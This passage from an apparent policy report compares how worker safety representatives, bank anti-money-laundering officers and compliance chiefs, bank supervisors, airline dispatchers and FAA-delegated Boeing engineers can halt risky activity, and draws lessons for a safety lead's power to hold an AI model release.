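Swedish employers asked the authority more than 1,000 times over a period of years to lift safety stops, according to *Över 1 000 strider om skyddsombudsstopp* in Aktuellt i Politiken, a newspaper linked to the Social Democrats. The total number of stops is probably much higher, because employers need not report stops they accept. The figure also doesn't show how many stops the authority upheld, which would be a better guide to whether representatives exercise good judgement.

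Sweden had about 96,000 union-appointed representatives in 2023, according to union figures in *Återrapportering av regeringsuppdraget om att fler ska vilja engagera sig som skyddsombud* (2024), published by the same inspectorate under its Swedish name, Arbetsmiljöverket. A thousand contested stops would be about one for every 96 representatives over the whole period. Disputes are rare on this measure, which could mean that representatives are careful or that they are reluctant to act.

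In focus groups for the inspectorate, union participants said that insecure employment and fear of falling out with managers and colleagues discouraged people from becoming safety representatives. A legal ban on retaliation evidently does not prevent the strain that stopping work puts on relationships with colleagues. Union participants also said safety representatives had too little time for the role, though employers' representatives thought most had enough. These views came from 54 experienced participants, many of them officials of unions and employers' organisations, so they cannot show how common the fear of falling out is.

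Limited access to workplaces also restricts how representatives can use their powers. Sweden has around 1,500 regional representatives for workplaces without a local one, but they may enter only where the union has a member and no safety committee exists. Unions want access wherever they have a collective agreement. Three state inquiries since 2007 supported this, but parliament repeatedly voted it down (Daver, 2026, *IF Metall backar om portade skyddsombud*). In November 2026 the industrial union IF Metall paused its efforts to gain this access through collective agreements and sought a change in the law instead.

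The most recent of those inquiries, in 2022, found that regional representatives were cost-effective and greatly benefited society. But that conclusion covers all their work, including advice and routine visits, so it does not show how stops affect injuries. Simply comparing injury rates would not show this either, because representatives are likely to order more stops where the work is more dangerous.

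### Safety powers during labour disputes

Employers have reason to fear misuse of stops. A stop costs them money, the representative's union may be negotiating pay with them at the time, and in Sweden they cannot recover the loss from the representative. A union could in principle use repeated stops to pressure a company without calling a strike. Svenskt Näringsliv, the Swedish employers' confederation, wants independent advisers to replace regional representatives. This proposal would reduce union control over the role, but it is not in itself evidence that unions have abused stops.

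Sweden's main safeguard against baseless stops is a quick visit from an inspector. Such a stop will normally last a day or two, and the employer can resume work as soon as the authority refuses to impose a ban. Australian workers who stop must remain available for suitable alternative work, which makes a direction to stop work less useful as a substitute for a strike. A court or tribunal can also disqualify a representative, for a fixed period or indefinitely, for using a power for an improper purpose or misusing information obtained through the role. Anyone harmed by the misuse can apply, as can the regulator.

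It is often hard to say what counts as an improper purpose. In New Zealand, which has similar notices, representatives issued five to Auckland's health board in 2021 over a failure to provide patient attenders after strike action ended, according to WorkSafe New Zealand's *Health Sector Provisional Improvement Notice Reviews Last Five Years*. A ward that lacks attenders can be unsafe whatever the state of negotiations, but an employer might see the timing as a continuation of the dispute. Several other notices concerned understaffing, which is both a safety problem and a standard subject of bargaining. An outside inspector can judge whether the hazard is real without deciding what the representative's motives were.

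### Workers are protected, the public is not

Swedish representatives can stop work only when it endangers an employee. Australian representatives can generally act only on matters that affect, or may affect, workers in their own group, with an exception for other groups in the same business. If the safety lead with the Friday memo were also an elected representative, the lead could stop colleagues from handling a live pathogen without protection, but not the release of a model that explains to strangers how to culture one.

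Extending the Swedish test from "employee" to "person" would not be enough, because the danger would still have to be immediate and someone might misuse a model months after release. The authority would also need inspectors who could assess a disputed test result by the next day, which is much harder than seeing that a roof has no guard rail.

Elections might also work differently in an AI company. A roofer who votes for a cautious representative is protecting their own life. An AI developer's employees would mostly be protecting people outside the company, and employees who own shares could lose money from a delay. They might prefer a candidate who was unlikely to use the power.

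## Banks: officers who can hold a payment and supervisors who can cap a bank, 1986–2025

Elected safety representatives can stop work to protect colleagues, whereas an anti-money-laundering officer in a British bank can hold up a payment to protect people outside it. Firms covered by the UK's money-laundering regulations must normally appoint such an officer, known in law as the nominated officer. Staff who suspect that a customer's money comes from crime report it to this officer, and the bank must then wait while the authorities decide whether to object.

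The arrangement for holding suspicious payments began with a law on drug money. Section 24 of the Drug Trafficking Offences Act 1986 (*Offence of assisting drug traffickers*) made it a crime to help a trafficker keep the proceeds, punishable by up to 14 years in prison. A banker with suspicions could avoid the offence by telling the police and making the payment only with their consent. Since 2003 a similar procedure has covered the proceeds of any crime.

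### A hold that management cannot lift

Under the *Proceeds of Crime Act 2002*, a bank clerk who moves money they suspect comes from crime risks prosecution. The clerk has a defence if they first report the suspicion and get "appropriate consent", which inside a company means the nominated officer's consent.

Under section 336 of the *Proceeds of Crime Act 2002*, the officer must report to the National Crime Agency (NCA), the police body that handles serious and organised crime, before consenting to a payment. The officer may then consent if the agency agrees, if it does not refuse within a notice period, or if it refuses and a further waiting period runs out. An officer who consents in any other circumstances while knowing or suspecting that the payment involves criminal money faces up to five years in prison. The official explanatory note to *Section 336* confirms that an officer who genuinely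 does not suspect laundering commits no offence by consenting.

The Act gives the chief executive no power to consent in the officer's place. A chief executive who knew of the suspicion and still ordered the payment could face a money-laundering charge. Appointing a more agreeable officer would not help much, because a successor who shared the suspicion would risk the same prison sentence.

### One payment through the calendar

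Suppose on Friday 5 June 2026 a customer of a London bank asks to send £40,000 abroad. A clerk suspects the money came from fraud and tells the nominated officer, who agrees and reports to the NCA that afternoon. The report must explain the suspicion, describe the money and specify the proposed payment.

The notice period lasts seven working days and starts on the next working day, so it runs from Monday 8 June to the end of Tuesday 16 June. If the agency agrees on Wednesday 10 June, the payment can go out that day. If the agency does not reply, the officer may consent from Wednesday 17 June.

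Now suppose the agency refuses on Thursday 11 June. That day is the first of a 31-day moratorium, which includes weekends and ends on Saturday 11 July. Investigators use the time to look for evidence and perhaps get a court order freezing the account. If they have no order by then, the bank can pay on Monday 13 July.

Investigators who need longer must apply to a court before the moratorium ends. Section 336A of the *Proceeds of Crime Act 2002* allows an extension only if they are working diligently and quickly, need more time, and can show that the extension is reasonable. Each extension can last up to 31 days, and extensions can total at most 186 days. Six full extensions would hold the £40,000 until 13 January 2027. The hold can also continue while a court is considering an application.

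The officer can therefore start a hold on suspicion alone, while the state has to give stronger reasons the longer the hold lasts. This would suit a disputed safety finding at an AI developer, where the person who raises the alarm rarely has proof. But the payment is released if the agency doesn't respond, so the system depends on the agency having enough staff to read the reports. The agency currently manages this, taking 2.8 days on average to reach a decision in 2024–25, according to CILEx Regulation's *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2025* (2026).

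Parliament set a stricter rule for suspected terrorist money, which it considered a more serious danger. If the agency refuses a request, there is no moratorium after which the bank may pay, so the refusal stands until the agency reverses it.

### What the agency will not decide

The National Crime Agency's *Understanding DAMLs and DATFs* (2025) warns firms that consent provides only a defence to a money-laundering charge, not approval or permission. The agency therefore now calls a request for consent a DAML, short for defence against money laundering. It will not advise a bank on what to do or choose between two possible payments. The bank remains responsible for its decision and cannot treat the agency's lack of objection as confirmation that a payment is clean.

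The guidance also shows how a hold with strong legal backing can still fail through administrative lapses. A refusal may arrive by telephone while the named contact is on holiday, or a colleague may remove the restriction on an account without proper oversight. The agency recommends a shared mailbox and regular tests of automatic restrictions. A developer would need similar precautions if its release system could publish a model while the safety lead was unavailable.

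A more serious limitation is that the money must already be criminal when the officer asks for consent. The officer cannot use this procedure to stop a customer from sending lawful savings to a romance fraudster, because the money becomes criminal only after the fraudster receives it. Since October 2024, separate payment rules have let banks delay payments they suspect involve this kind of fraud for up to four business days. Releasing a dangerous model is more like the savings transfer than laundering, since any crime would come afterwards.

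### What the holds achieve

Most suspicious activity reports (SARs) do not hold up a transaction. Firms sent the NCA 866,616 SARs in 2024–25, and only 57,666 asked for consent, according to the IPA's *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2024-25 and updated SARs guidance* (2026). Freezing orders and other measures following those requests denied suspected criminals a record £382.6 million, up from £240.1 million the year before. The Paypers' *UK authorities freeze GBP 383 mln in suspected criminal funds* attributed the record partly to increased enforcement capacity, so better reports may not explain all of the rise.

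Figures in the National Crime Agency's *SARs Annual Report 2024* (2024) imply that it refused only about 5 per cent of the 57,081 requests it received in 2023–24. It later granted 906 requests it had first refused. The low refusal rate could mean that officers hold too many legitimate payments, or that the agency lacks the evidence or investigators to stop more criminal ones, and the figures are not enough to tell which.

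An impact assessment by the UK government (2023) found that the number of requests for consent rose by 81 per cent between 2018–19 and 2019–20, and that many offered no opportunity to seize assets. Banks can operate an account without asking for consent below a set value, which the government raised from £250 to £1,000 in January 2023. Requests fell from 74,431 in 2022–23 to 57,081 the following year, while the number of freezing orders, restraints and forfeitures rose from 1,639 to 1,785. Removing small cases evidently did not stop investigators from finding useful ones. The limit is now £3,000.

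A customer may sue a bank that delays a payment. Jayesh Shah sued HSBC over losses of more than $300 million that he blamed on its delays to several transfers, but the High Court rejected his claim in 2012 after finding that the staff's suspicions were genuine. Parliament has since added express protection from civil liability for reports made in good faith. An AI safety lead would need similar protection, because a delayed launch could cost customers and shareholders far more than a delayed payment.

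### An American compliance chief whom only the board can remove

Rule 38a-1 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) gives an investment fund's chief compliance officer more job security but less power. The SEC adopted the rule in December 2003, after discovering that some fund managers had let favoured clients trade at other investors' expense.

Each fund must have written procedures to prevent breaches of securities law and a chief compliance officer to administer them. The board appoints the officer and sets their pay, and only the board can remove them from the role. Each decision needs a majority of the independent directors, who have no significant ties to the company managing the fund. At least once a year, the officer must report to the board in writing and meet the independent directors without management present.

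The rule also bars anyone at the fund or its management company from coercing, manipulating, misleading or fraudulently influencing the compliance chief. This goes further than a ban on retaliation, which usually applies only after an employee has objected. A research manager who hid a failed test from the Friday memo's author would break a similar rule, even if the author never learned enough to complain.

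But rule 38a-1 gives the compliance chief no express power to stop a trade, so the chief must persuade management or the board to do it. Many compliance chiefs also work for the management company and may hope for promotions there that the fund's directors do not control.

### The dismissed risk head at HBOS

Paul Moore had no such protection at HBOS, the British bank formed in 2001 by the merger of Halifax and Bank of Scotland. As head of group regulatory risk, he warned that aggressive sales growth was outpacing the bank's controls. In November 2004 the chief executive, James Crosby, told him he was losing his job. HBOS chose a sales manager with no background in risk management as its new group risk director.

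Moore brought a whistleblowing claim, which HBOS settled in 2005 on confidential terms. The accountancy firm KPMG investigated his allegations for the bank and did not support them. The Financial Services Authority (FSA), then the regulator, accepted KPMG's conclusions. Moore described his allegations to a parliamentary committee in February 2009, after the government had helped rescue HBOS. Crosby denied them but resigned as deputy chairman of the FSA.

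Moore's advice might not have saved HBOS, because his job was to watch for breaches of regulation, particularly in sales, and the largest losses came from lending to companies. But the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards (2013), in *An accident waiting to happen*, found a wider weakness in how HBOS treated risk staff. Successive group risk directors lacked experience in risk management, had less influence than the divisions they oversaw, and knew that their career prospects lay elsewhere in the bank, which gave them a reason not to obstruct a division they might want to run.

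### New protection and new liability after 2008

A 2013 EU directive bars a bank from removing its head of risk without prior approval from the board members who oversee management, and requires that the head of risk be able to go directly to those members. A 2024 amendment extended this protection to the heads of the bank's other control functions, including compliance.

The directive does not give the head of risk a veto, but the European Banking Authority, which writes detailed guidance for national supervisors, lets a bank grant one over decisions made below board level, such as a large loan. A bank that does so must specify what the veto covers, how a manager can appeal and when the board becomes involved. These are sensible terms for a binding recommendation, but a bank can choose to keep its head of risk advisory.

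Since March 2016, the UK has held senior bank managers personally accountable for the areas they run. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, regulators must approve the people in a bank's most important posts, including the heads of risk and compliance and the money-laundering officer. Each has a written statement of responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can penalise the manager if they failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Parliament originally planned to make managers prove that they had taken such steps, but it dropped this before the regime began, so the regulator must prove that they had not.

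Writing down each executive's responsibilities makes it harder for executives to blame one another. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks' safety, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 because he had not done enough to check that a supplier was ready for the bank's failed computer migration in 2018. In 2018 regulators fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 after he tried to identify the author of an anonymous letter of complaint. Under similar rules, an AI developer's chief executive would have to personally explain why it had been reasonable to ignore the safety lead.

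Critics consider the regime slow and costly. In July 2025 the Treasury and the regulators proposed requiring advance approval for fewer roles, deciding on applicants faster, and giving firms more time to fill a post temporarily. The Treasury also wanted to repeal the separate statutory scheme under which firms certify less senior staff, so that regulators could design a lighter one. The proposals were meant to halve the administrative burden while keeping the principle of personal responsibility.

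### Evidence on strong risk functions

Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, provide some of the best evidence that the status of risk staff matters. They scored more than 70 large American banking groups on the strength and independence of their risk management between 1995 and 2010. A group scored higher if its chief risk officer was a senior executive and well paid relative to the chief executive, and if the board's risk committee was experienced and met often. Groups with higher scores before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans, less exposure to extreme losses and better returns during it.

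Careful boards may choose both a strong risk officer and safer loans, in which case the officer's status would not be the cause of the lower risk. Ellul and Yerramilli reduced this problem by tracking changes within the same group over time and comparing each year's risk with the previous year's score. They could not eliminate it because no regulator has assigned risk officers to banks at random.

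Reporting lines seem to matter too. *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) found that banks whose chief risk officer reported to the board lost less during the crisis than those whose officer reported to the chief executive. Both studies measured influence and access, so they do not show what a formal power to stop a loan would add.

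### The compliance chief who did not close outlets

Thomas Haider, chief compliance officer of the American money-transfer company MoneyGram until 2008, had the formal power to close outlets for compliance reasons. Fraudsters were persuading victims to send money through MoneyGram by promising prizes or posing as relatives in trouble. Some outlet owners were helping the fraudsters.

Haider's department received thousands of complaints that identified suspicious outlets. In December 2014 the Treasury's financial crime agency, FinCEN, imposed a $1 million penalty on him personally. That month, FinCEN and federal prosecutors also asked a court to enforce the penalty and bar him from the industry. Haider argued that for failures in an anti-money-laundering programme, the law allowed penalties only against the company. A federal judge in Minnesota rejected this argument in January 2016.

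He settled in May 2017, paying $250,000 and accepting a three-year ban from compliance work at money-transfer companies. He admitted failing to close outlets despite strong evidence that they were involved in fraud. He also accepted responsibility for a structure in which the staff who reported suspicious activity did not receive the fraud department's information.

MoneyGram had earlier admitted that its sales executives resisted proposals to close outlets, so Haider faced the commercial pressure that a veto is supposed to help an officer withstand. He had the authority to close outlets but, as at Davis-Besse, it went unused. The case also shows why liability has to match authority, because punishing a compliance chief who could only recommend closures would have been much harder to justify.

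### Does personal liability make officers too cautious?

Officers who fear prosecution may report anything slightly unusual to protect themselves. The Law Commission, an independent body that recommends legal reforms in England and Wales, examined this problem in *Anti-money laundering* (2019). It concluded that the threat of individual criminal liability "encourages defensive reporting", according to Legal Futures' *Law Commission rejects lawyers’ plea to narrow AML reporting*. Mayer Brown's *UK Money Laundering and the Future of SARs* (2019) notes that 15 per cent of the reports in the Commission's sample did not meet the legal threshold of suspicion.

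That is a real drawback, but the same figure means most of the sampled reports did meet the threshold. The 56 responses to the commission's consultation mainly favoured keeping the framework, according to Ropes & Gray's *Anti Money Laundering Law Commission Proposes Reforms to the SARs Regime* (2019). Respondents also complained that the law was poorly understood and that guidance was lacking on what a report should contain. The barrister Jonathan Fisher blamed Parliament for never clearly defining suspicion. If vagueness is a large part of the problem, a clearer threshold would reduce unnecessary reports without removing liability.

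An officer who wrongly consents to a payment commits an offence only if they know or suspect that it is criminal. But an officer in a regulated firm can commit a separate offence by failing to report when there were reasonable grounds for suspicion, even if they noticed nothing. The second offence gives an anxious officer more reason than the first to report every doubtful case.

American enforcement has usually targeted worse conduct. In 2015 Andrew Ceresney, then the SEC's enforcement director, said its cases against compliance chiefs generally involved taking part in misconduct, misleading the regulator or a "wholesale failure" to do the job. Haider's admissions fit the last description. Such a standard allows for ordinary mistakes, but officers have to trust prosecutors to keep to it.

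An AI safety lead would face more pressure to approve than a bank officer does. Reporting an innocent payment costs the bank little, and the officer rarely hears about it again, but stopping a launch without good reason would cost the developer a great deal and certainly bring the safety lead complaints. Some liability for ignoring a known danger could offset that pressure. Too much liability could leave the post to people who do not understand the risk they are taking, especially if management also controls the team's budget.

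Regulators sometimes punish an officer who lacks support. In 2016 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority fined Steven Smith, the former anti-money-laundering officer of Sonali Bank's British subsidiary, £17,900 and banned him from similar roles. It penalised him for reassuring the board that controls were working despite warnings from internal auditors, and for not pressing hard enough for more staff. A board that underfunds a safety team should still not be able to pass all the blame to the team's head.

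### Orders from outside the bank

Since 1966, American bank supervisors have also had the power to issue cease-and-desist orders against breaches of the law and "unsafe or unsound" practices. The supervisor serves a notice of charges, and a hearing normally follows 30 to 60 days later. Most banks consent to an order instead of fighting it. If a practice threatens to make the bank insolvent or seriously weaken it before the case ends, the supervisor can issue a temporary order that takes effect immediately. The bank then has ten days to ask a court to suspend the temporary order.

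Supervisors can impose daily fines for defying an order, remove executives and ban them from banking. Anyone who knowingly violates a ban commits a crime. Congress did not define an unsafe or unsound practice, which lets supervisors respond to new dangers but also lets banks dispute what counts as one. In October 2025 two of the main supervisors proposed a definition tied largely to material financial harm. It would make orders more predictable but harder to use against warning signs that have not yet affected a bank's finances.

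Supervisors have kept teams of resident examiners at large banks for decades. Like the resident inspectors at nuclear plants, these examiners depend on their superiors to act on what they find. In 2012, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York dismissed Carmen Segarra, one of its examiners at Goldman Sachs. She alleged that her superiors dismissed her for refusing to change a finding that Goldman lacked an adequate conflict-of-interest policy. The New York Fed said the reason was her performance, and the courts rejected her lawsuit without deciding which account was true.

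Access to information does not guarantee that examiners will act on it, as the Wells Fargo case also shows. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which oversees national banks, found in a 2017 review of its own supervision that its examiners had known by January 2010 of about 700 internal complaints at the bank related to sales incentives. The examiners raised the complaints with the head of retail banking, but the agency found no record that they had investigated the cause.

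### The Wells Fargo asset cap, 2018–2025

Wells Fargo staff, under pressure to meet sales targets, had opened millions of accounts that customers might not have authorised. In September 2016 authorities fined the bank $185 million, less than 1 per cent of that year's profit. Other problems emerged later, including charges to borrowers for car insurance they did not need.

On 2 February 2018 the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo's parent company, which it supervises, from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets. The company consented to the order. The bank could still take deposits and make loans, so customers did not lose their bank, but new business had to fit under the cap. The company had to submit plans for stronger board oversight and risk management, carry them out once the Fed approved them, and obtain an independent review of the results.

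The cap had no end date, so unlike a fine, it cost Wells Fargo money every year the company delayed, as its competitors expanded. JPMorgan Chase grew from about $2.5 trillion in assets at the end of 2017 to $4 trillion at the end of 2024, while Wells Fargo remained at about $1.9 trillion. In April 2020, the Fed excluded emergency pandemic loans to small businesses from the cap.

The Fed lifted the cap on 3 June 2025 after concluding that Wells Fargo had met the conditions, which included putting its new governance and risk programmes into practice and completing the outside review. Other parts of the order remained in force. Since 2016 the company had changed its chief executive twice and replaced much of its board. It gave each full-time employee a $2,000 award to mark the cap's removal.

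Other supervisors were also enforcing orders against Wells Fargo during those seven years, so the cap alone does not explain the bank's repairs. The time it took to lift the cap also suggests that commercial pressure does not make a large organisation change quickly. But the bank could end the restriction only by showing the Fed that its repairs worked, not by paying a fine or promising to improve.

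## Aviation: company staff whose safety decisions managers may not overrule, before and after the 737 MAX

A British bank's nominated officer can hold up a payment alone, while American airlines split a comparable power between two employees. The captain and the dispatcher must both agree before a scheduled flight leaves. The dispatcher plans the flight from the ground and monitors the aircraft on its way. The captain and dispatcher each hold a personal certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the national aviation regulator, and can lose it for acting carelessly.

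Aircraft manufacturers also employ engineers who can lawfully refuse to approve a design or a finished aircraft, because the FAA delegates its authority to them. Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, exposed how commercial pressure can weaken this arrangement, and Congress tried to fix it in 2020.

### Two signatures for every flight

*Responsibility for dispatch release*, in the government's online edition of its regulations (eCFR), requires an airline to prepare a release for each flight from information the dispatcher provides. The captain and dispatcher may sign it "only if they both believe that the flight can be made with safety". Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), a dispatcher may let someone else sign for a particular flight but may not delegate the decision to dispatch.

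If the captain and the dispatcher disagree about whether a flight is safe, it does not leave as planned. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Responsibility for operational control* (2014) makes the dispatcher responsible for cancelling or replanning a flight if either of them thinks it cannot operate safely. For example, if thunderstorms are building near Chicago, the captain may be content to go while the dispatcher thinks the aircraft has too little fuel to divert. The operations manager can offer more fuel, another route or a later departure, but cannot sign the flight's release in the dispatcher's place.

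The signature rule does not forbid substitutes, so the manager could ask a different dispatcher to look at the flight, but that dispatcher would also need an FAA certificate and would have to believe the flight was safe. Once a flight is in the air, the Code of Federal Regulations' *14 CFR 121.627* (2016) similarly bars the captain from continuing towards the destination if either the captain or the dispatcher thinks the flight cannot finish safely, unless the captain sees no safer course.

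Dispatchers work for the airline, so they can also add to the pressure on a crew. Alaska Airlines Flight 261 crashed into the Pacific in January 2000, killing all 88 people aboard, after its pilots struggled with a jammed part of the tail. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, found that the airline's dispatch staff appeared to have tried to influence the crew to continue to San Francisco instead of diverting to Los Angeles. The captain chose Los Angeles anyway, but the part failed completely before he could land. An FAA circular records the NTSB's recommendation that airlines stop suggesting continued flight for the sake of the schedule.

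An AI developer could adopt the same arrangement by requiring both the head of product and the safety lead to sign off on a release. It would lack a useful feature of the aviation version, in which the captain shares the risk by traveling on the aircraft.

### Inspectors whom a hangar manager cannot overrule

Airlines must also list the maintenance jobs that could endanger a flight if done badly or with the wrong part. An inspector has to check these jobs, and the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) requires instructions that stop mechanics from inspecting their own work.

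Suppose a mechanic refits a flight-control part a few hours before departure and the inspector rejects the work. The hangar manager cannot clear the aircraft. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, only a supervisor in the inspection unit, or someone senior enough to have overall charge of both inspection and maintenance, may reverse the inspector's decision. Below that senior level, the airline must keep the two functions separate.

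This clause is close to a binding recommendation with a defined override. Its weak point is that the senior executive who can reverse a decision also has to get aircraft out on time. The clause does not require the executive to record the reasons for a reversal or tell the FAA about it.

US passenger airlines went almost 16 years without a major crash, from February 2009 to January 2025. Better aircraft, training and incident reporting all contributed, so we can't tell from this record how much these two vetoes added. But airlines have been able to run scheduled flights while giving fairly junior employees the power to stop one.

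### Boeing employees who act for the FAA

The FAA certifies a new airliner's design, and later someone must confirm that each finished aircraft matches it and is safe to fly. The agency has too few engineers to check everything itself, and Congress has long allowed it to delegate. Under its Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) programme, the FAA authorises a unit inside a company to make many of these findings. The FAA (2026) describes Boeing's unit as an independent group that represents the agency within the company.

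Boeing pays the members of the unit. At the time of the MAX crashes, the unit had about 1,500 members, and the FAA office that supervised them had roughly 40 staff. A member who finds that a part does not meet the standard can refuse to sign, and a production manager has no authority to sign instead.

Delegation has advantages because engineers who have spent years on an aircraft know it better than a visiting official does, and waiting for a government engineer to check every drawing would delay all changes, including safety improvements. But Boeing's unit lacked the separation between doing work and approving it that airlines must impose on mechanics. World of Aviation reported that the Transportation Department's inspector general had confirmed cases in which an engineer worked on a design and then approved it for the FAA. The inspector general's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and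 Delegation Processes*, published in February 2021, concluded that the unit's structure did not ensure that members were adequately independent. The FAA accepted all 14 of the report's recommendations.

### What the 737 MAX inquiries found

The MAX had new flight-control software, MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. In both crashes, a false reading activated MCAS repeatedly and the pilots lost control.

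In *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), the House Transportation Committee blamed faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by Boeing's management and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". Staff of the committee's Democratic majority wrote the report, but the inspector general's audit supports its concern about the engineers' independence.

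The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* also describes a survey that Boeing conducted of its delegated engineers in 2016, while it was developing the MAX. Of those who answered, 39 per cent had perceived undue pressure and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. Boeing therefore knew two years before the first crash that many of the engineers who were supposed to check its work felt pressure over their decisions, although the survey could not establish how many approvals were wrong.

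Boeing also did not tell the FAA the result of a 2012 simulator session. A Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly, and judged the outcome catastrophic. Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. The committee found that several of the delegated engineers knew about the result. According to Business Jet Traveler, one delegated engineer raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016 but did not relay them to the FAA, and they led to no adequate design change. No rule required Boeing to disclose the simulator result, and the committee argued that there should be one.

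When some of the FAA's own specialists objected to Boeing's plans, FAA managers overruled them "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020). One dispute was over whether debris from a failing engine could sever the MAX's rudder cables. So a delegated engineer who resisted pressure inside Boeing could not count on the FAA's support.

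In June 2019 and March 2020, the FAA sent Boeing letters of investigation about pressure on unit members (Claims Journal, 2020). In February 2021, it charged the company $5.4 million in deferred penalties for not keeping promises it made in a 2015 settlement, according to HSToday. Boeing also settled a separate case over alleged pressure on unit members at its 787 plant in South Carolina.

### The reform of 2020

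In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept delegation but gave the FAA control over who joins the unit. Under Title 49 of the U.S. Code, a company that designs aircraft needs the FAA's approval for every member it has selected since January 2022. The FAA must decide within 30 days and may not delegate the decision to the company. It can let a candidate start provisionally, but if it then rejects the candidate, it must review every finding that person made.

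The FAA may also withdraw its approval at any time and for any reason it considers appropriate. It must offer an appeal, but the engineer cannot take the decision to court. The agency can therefore remove an engineer who signs whatever production managers want, but an FAA manager who sided with Boeing could also remove a stubborn one. The approval section does not require Boeing to get the FAA's consent before taking someone off the unit, so these engineers lack the protection from removal that an American fund's compliance chief has.

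The Act bans supervisors at airliner manufacturers from interfering with a unit member's work. Interference includes harassment, threats and similarly blatant attempts to influence a decision, as well as giving the member other duties that conflict with the role. Subtler pressure, such as mentioning every morning how many aircraft are waiting for delivery, might be legal. Members must report interference to an office inside the company, which investigates and then reports to the FAA.

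A supervisor who breaks the ban can be fined personally, but only a small amount. An older version of *49 USC 46301* set the general maximum at $25,000 per violation for a company and $1,100 for an individual. Both maximums have since risen, but the one for individuals is still no more than a few thousand dollars. By comparison, TSB's former technology chief had to pay more than £80,000 under the British rules for bank managers.

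The Act also required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about a design to the FAA. That duty may matter more than the ban on interference, because it applies even when nobody has threatened an engineer.

### Pressure after the reform

Under the same Act, an expert panel reviewed Boeing's delegated unit, safety management and safety culture. Its February 2024 report contained 27 findings and 53 recommendations. The panel thought Boeing's reorganisation of the unit's management had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation, but some remained, particularly in setting members' pay and ranking staff for layoffs. The panel also found a disconnect between senior managers and other employees over safety culture.

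In September 2025 the FAA (2025) proposed fining Boeing $3,139,319 for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. In one incident, a unit member had determined that a 737 MAX did not meet the standards. A Boeing employee outside the unit pressed the member to sign anyway so that the company could meet its delivery schedule. Boeing also presented two unairworthy aircraft for airworthiness certificates.

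The incident offers some evidence both for and against delegation. The engineer had reached an unwelcome conclusion, and the FAA found out about the pressure and acted. But the colleague applied that pressure even though interference had been illegal for almost three years. The FAA directed its fines at the company and named no individual in its announcement.

Boeing paid the $3.1 million fine in full in January 2026, but the payment did not become public until September, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Boeing paid US$3.1 million fine to FAA over widespread safety violations* (2026). The FAA had asked for the maximum the law allowed. Boeing's revenue in 2024 was about $66.5 billion, so the fine equalled roughly 25 minutes of sales. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who led a Senate investigation of the company, said Boeing could absorb such fines as a cost of doing business.

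Spaceflight investigators had earlier proposed a more thorough separation of engineers from the managers responsible for the schedule. The space shuttle Columbia broke up in February 2003, killing its seven astronauts, after managers had turned down engineers' requests for images of possible damage to the wing. The accident board recommended that NASA set up an independent technical engineering authority, funded directly by headquarters and with no responsibility for cost or schedule. Only this authority could have waived technical requirements, and it would have independently verified that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA created a version of it, but the agency's administrator kept the final say. In June 2006 the chief engineer and the head of safety both opposed launching the shuttle Discovery because foam insulation might break off its fuel tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin,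 overruled them, reasoning that the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery flew safely, but if it had not, it would have been clear that Griffin had made the decision to launch.

### When the FAA stops the aircraft itself

The FAA can ground aircraft whether or not anyone at the manufacturer objects. It usually acts by issuing an airworthiness directive, a binding order to correct an unsafe condition. Nobody may fly an affected aircraft that does not comply. A directive can require a repair within months or an inspection before the next flight.

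After the first MAX crash, in October 2018, the FAA issued an emergency directive on how pilots should respond to the fault, and let the fleet keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. That December, the agency estimated that without a fix, the fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The second crash came in March 2019, before the fix was ready. China grounded the MAX first. The FAA grounded it two days later and lifted the order in November 2020.

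The FAA moved faster in January 2024. A panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 soon after take-off, because Boeing had delivered the aircraft without four bolts that should have held the panel in place. Nobody died. The FAA grounded 171 similar aircraft for inspection the next day. The decision was easier than the one in 2018 because inspectors could check for loose or missing bolts, whereas the danger of the MAX's software depended on how pilots would react to it.

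The FAA then refused to let Boeing build more than 38 MAX aircraft a month. Like the Federal Reserve's cap on Wells Fargo, this limit let ordinary business continue but prevented growth until the company fixed its problems. It had little effect at first, because quality problems and a strike kept output well below 38 a month for much of 2024. It began to constrain Boeing in 2025 as production recovered.

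The FAA approved a 737 MAX production rate of 42 a month in October 2025 and supported an increase to 47 in May 2026, after inspectors reviewed the production lines. Reports differ on whether the cap still exists. AviationPros' *FAA Approves Boeing's Next Max Production Increase, CEO Ortberg Says* reported that the agency lifted it in October 2025, while The Spokesman-Review's *Boeing wins FAA approval to ramp up 737 Max production* described output as still capped at 42 in May 2026. Either way, Boeing has gone through an FAA review before each increase.

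By September 2026, slow wing production was making it hard for Boeing to stabilize production at 47 737 MAX jets a month, according to Airways Magazine's *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX*. *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026) reported that the FAA had added the 737 to the production certificate for Boeing's Everett, Washington, factory. Boeing still had to complete an FAA audit before it could deliver aircraft from the new line there or raise production again.

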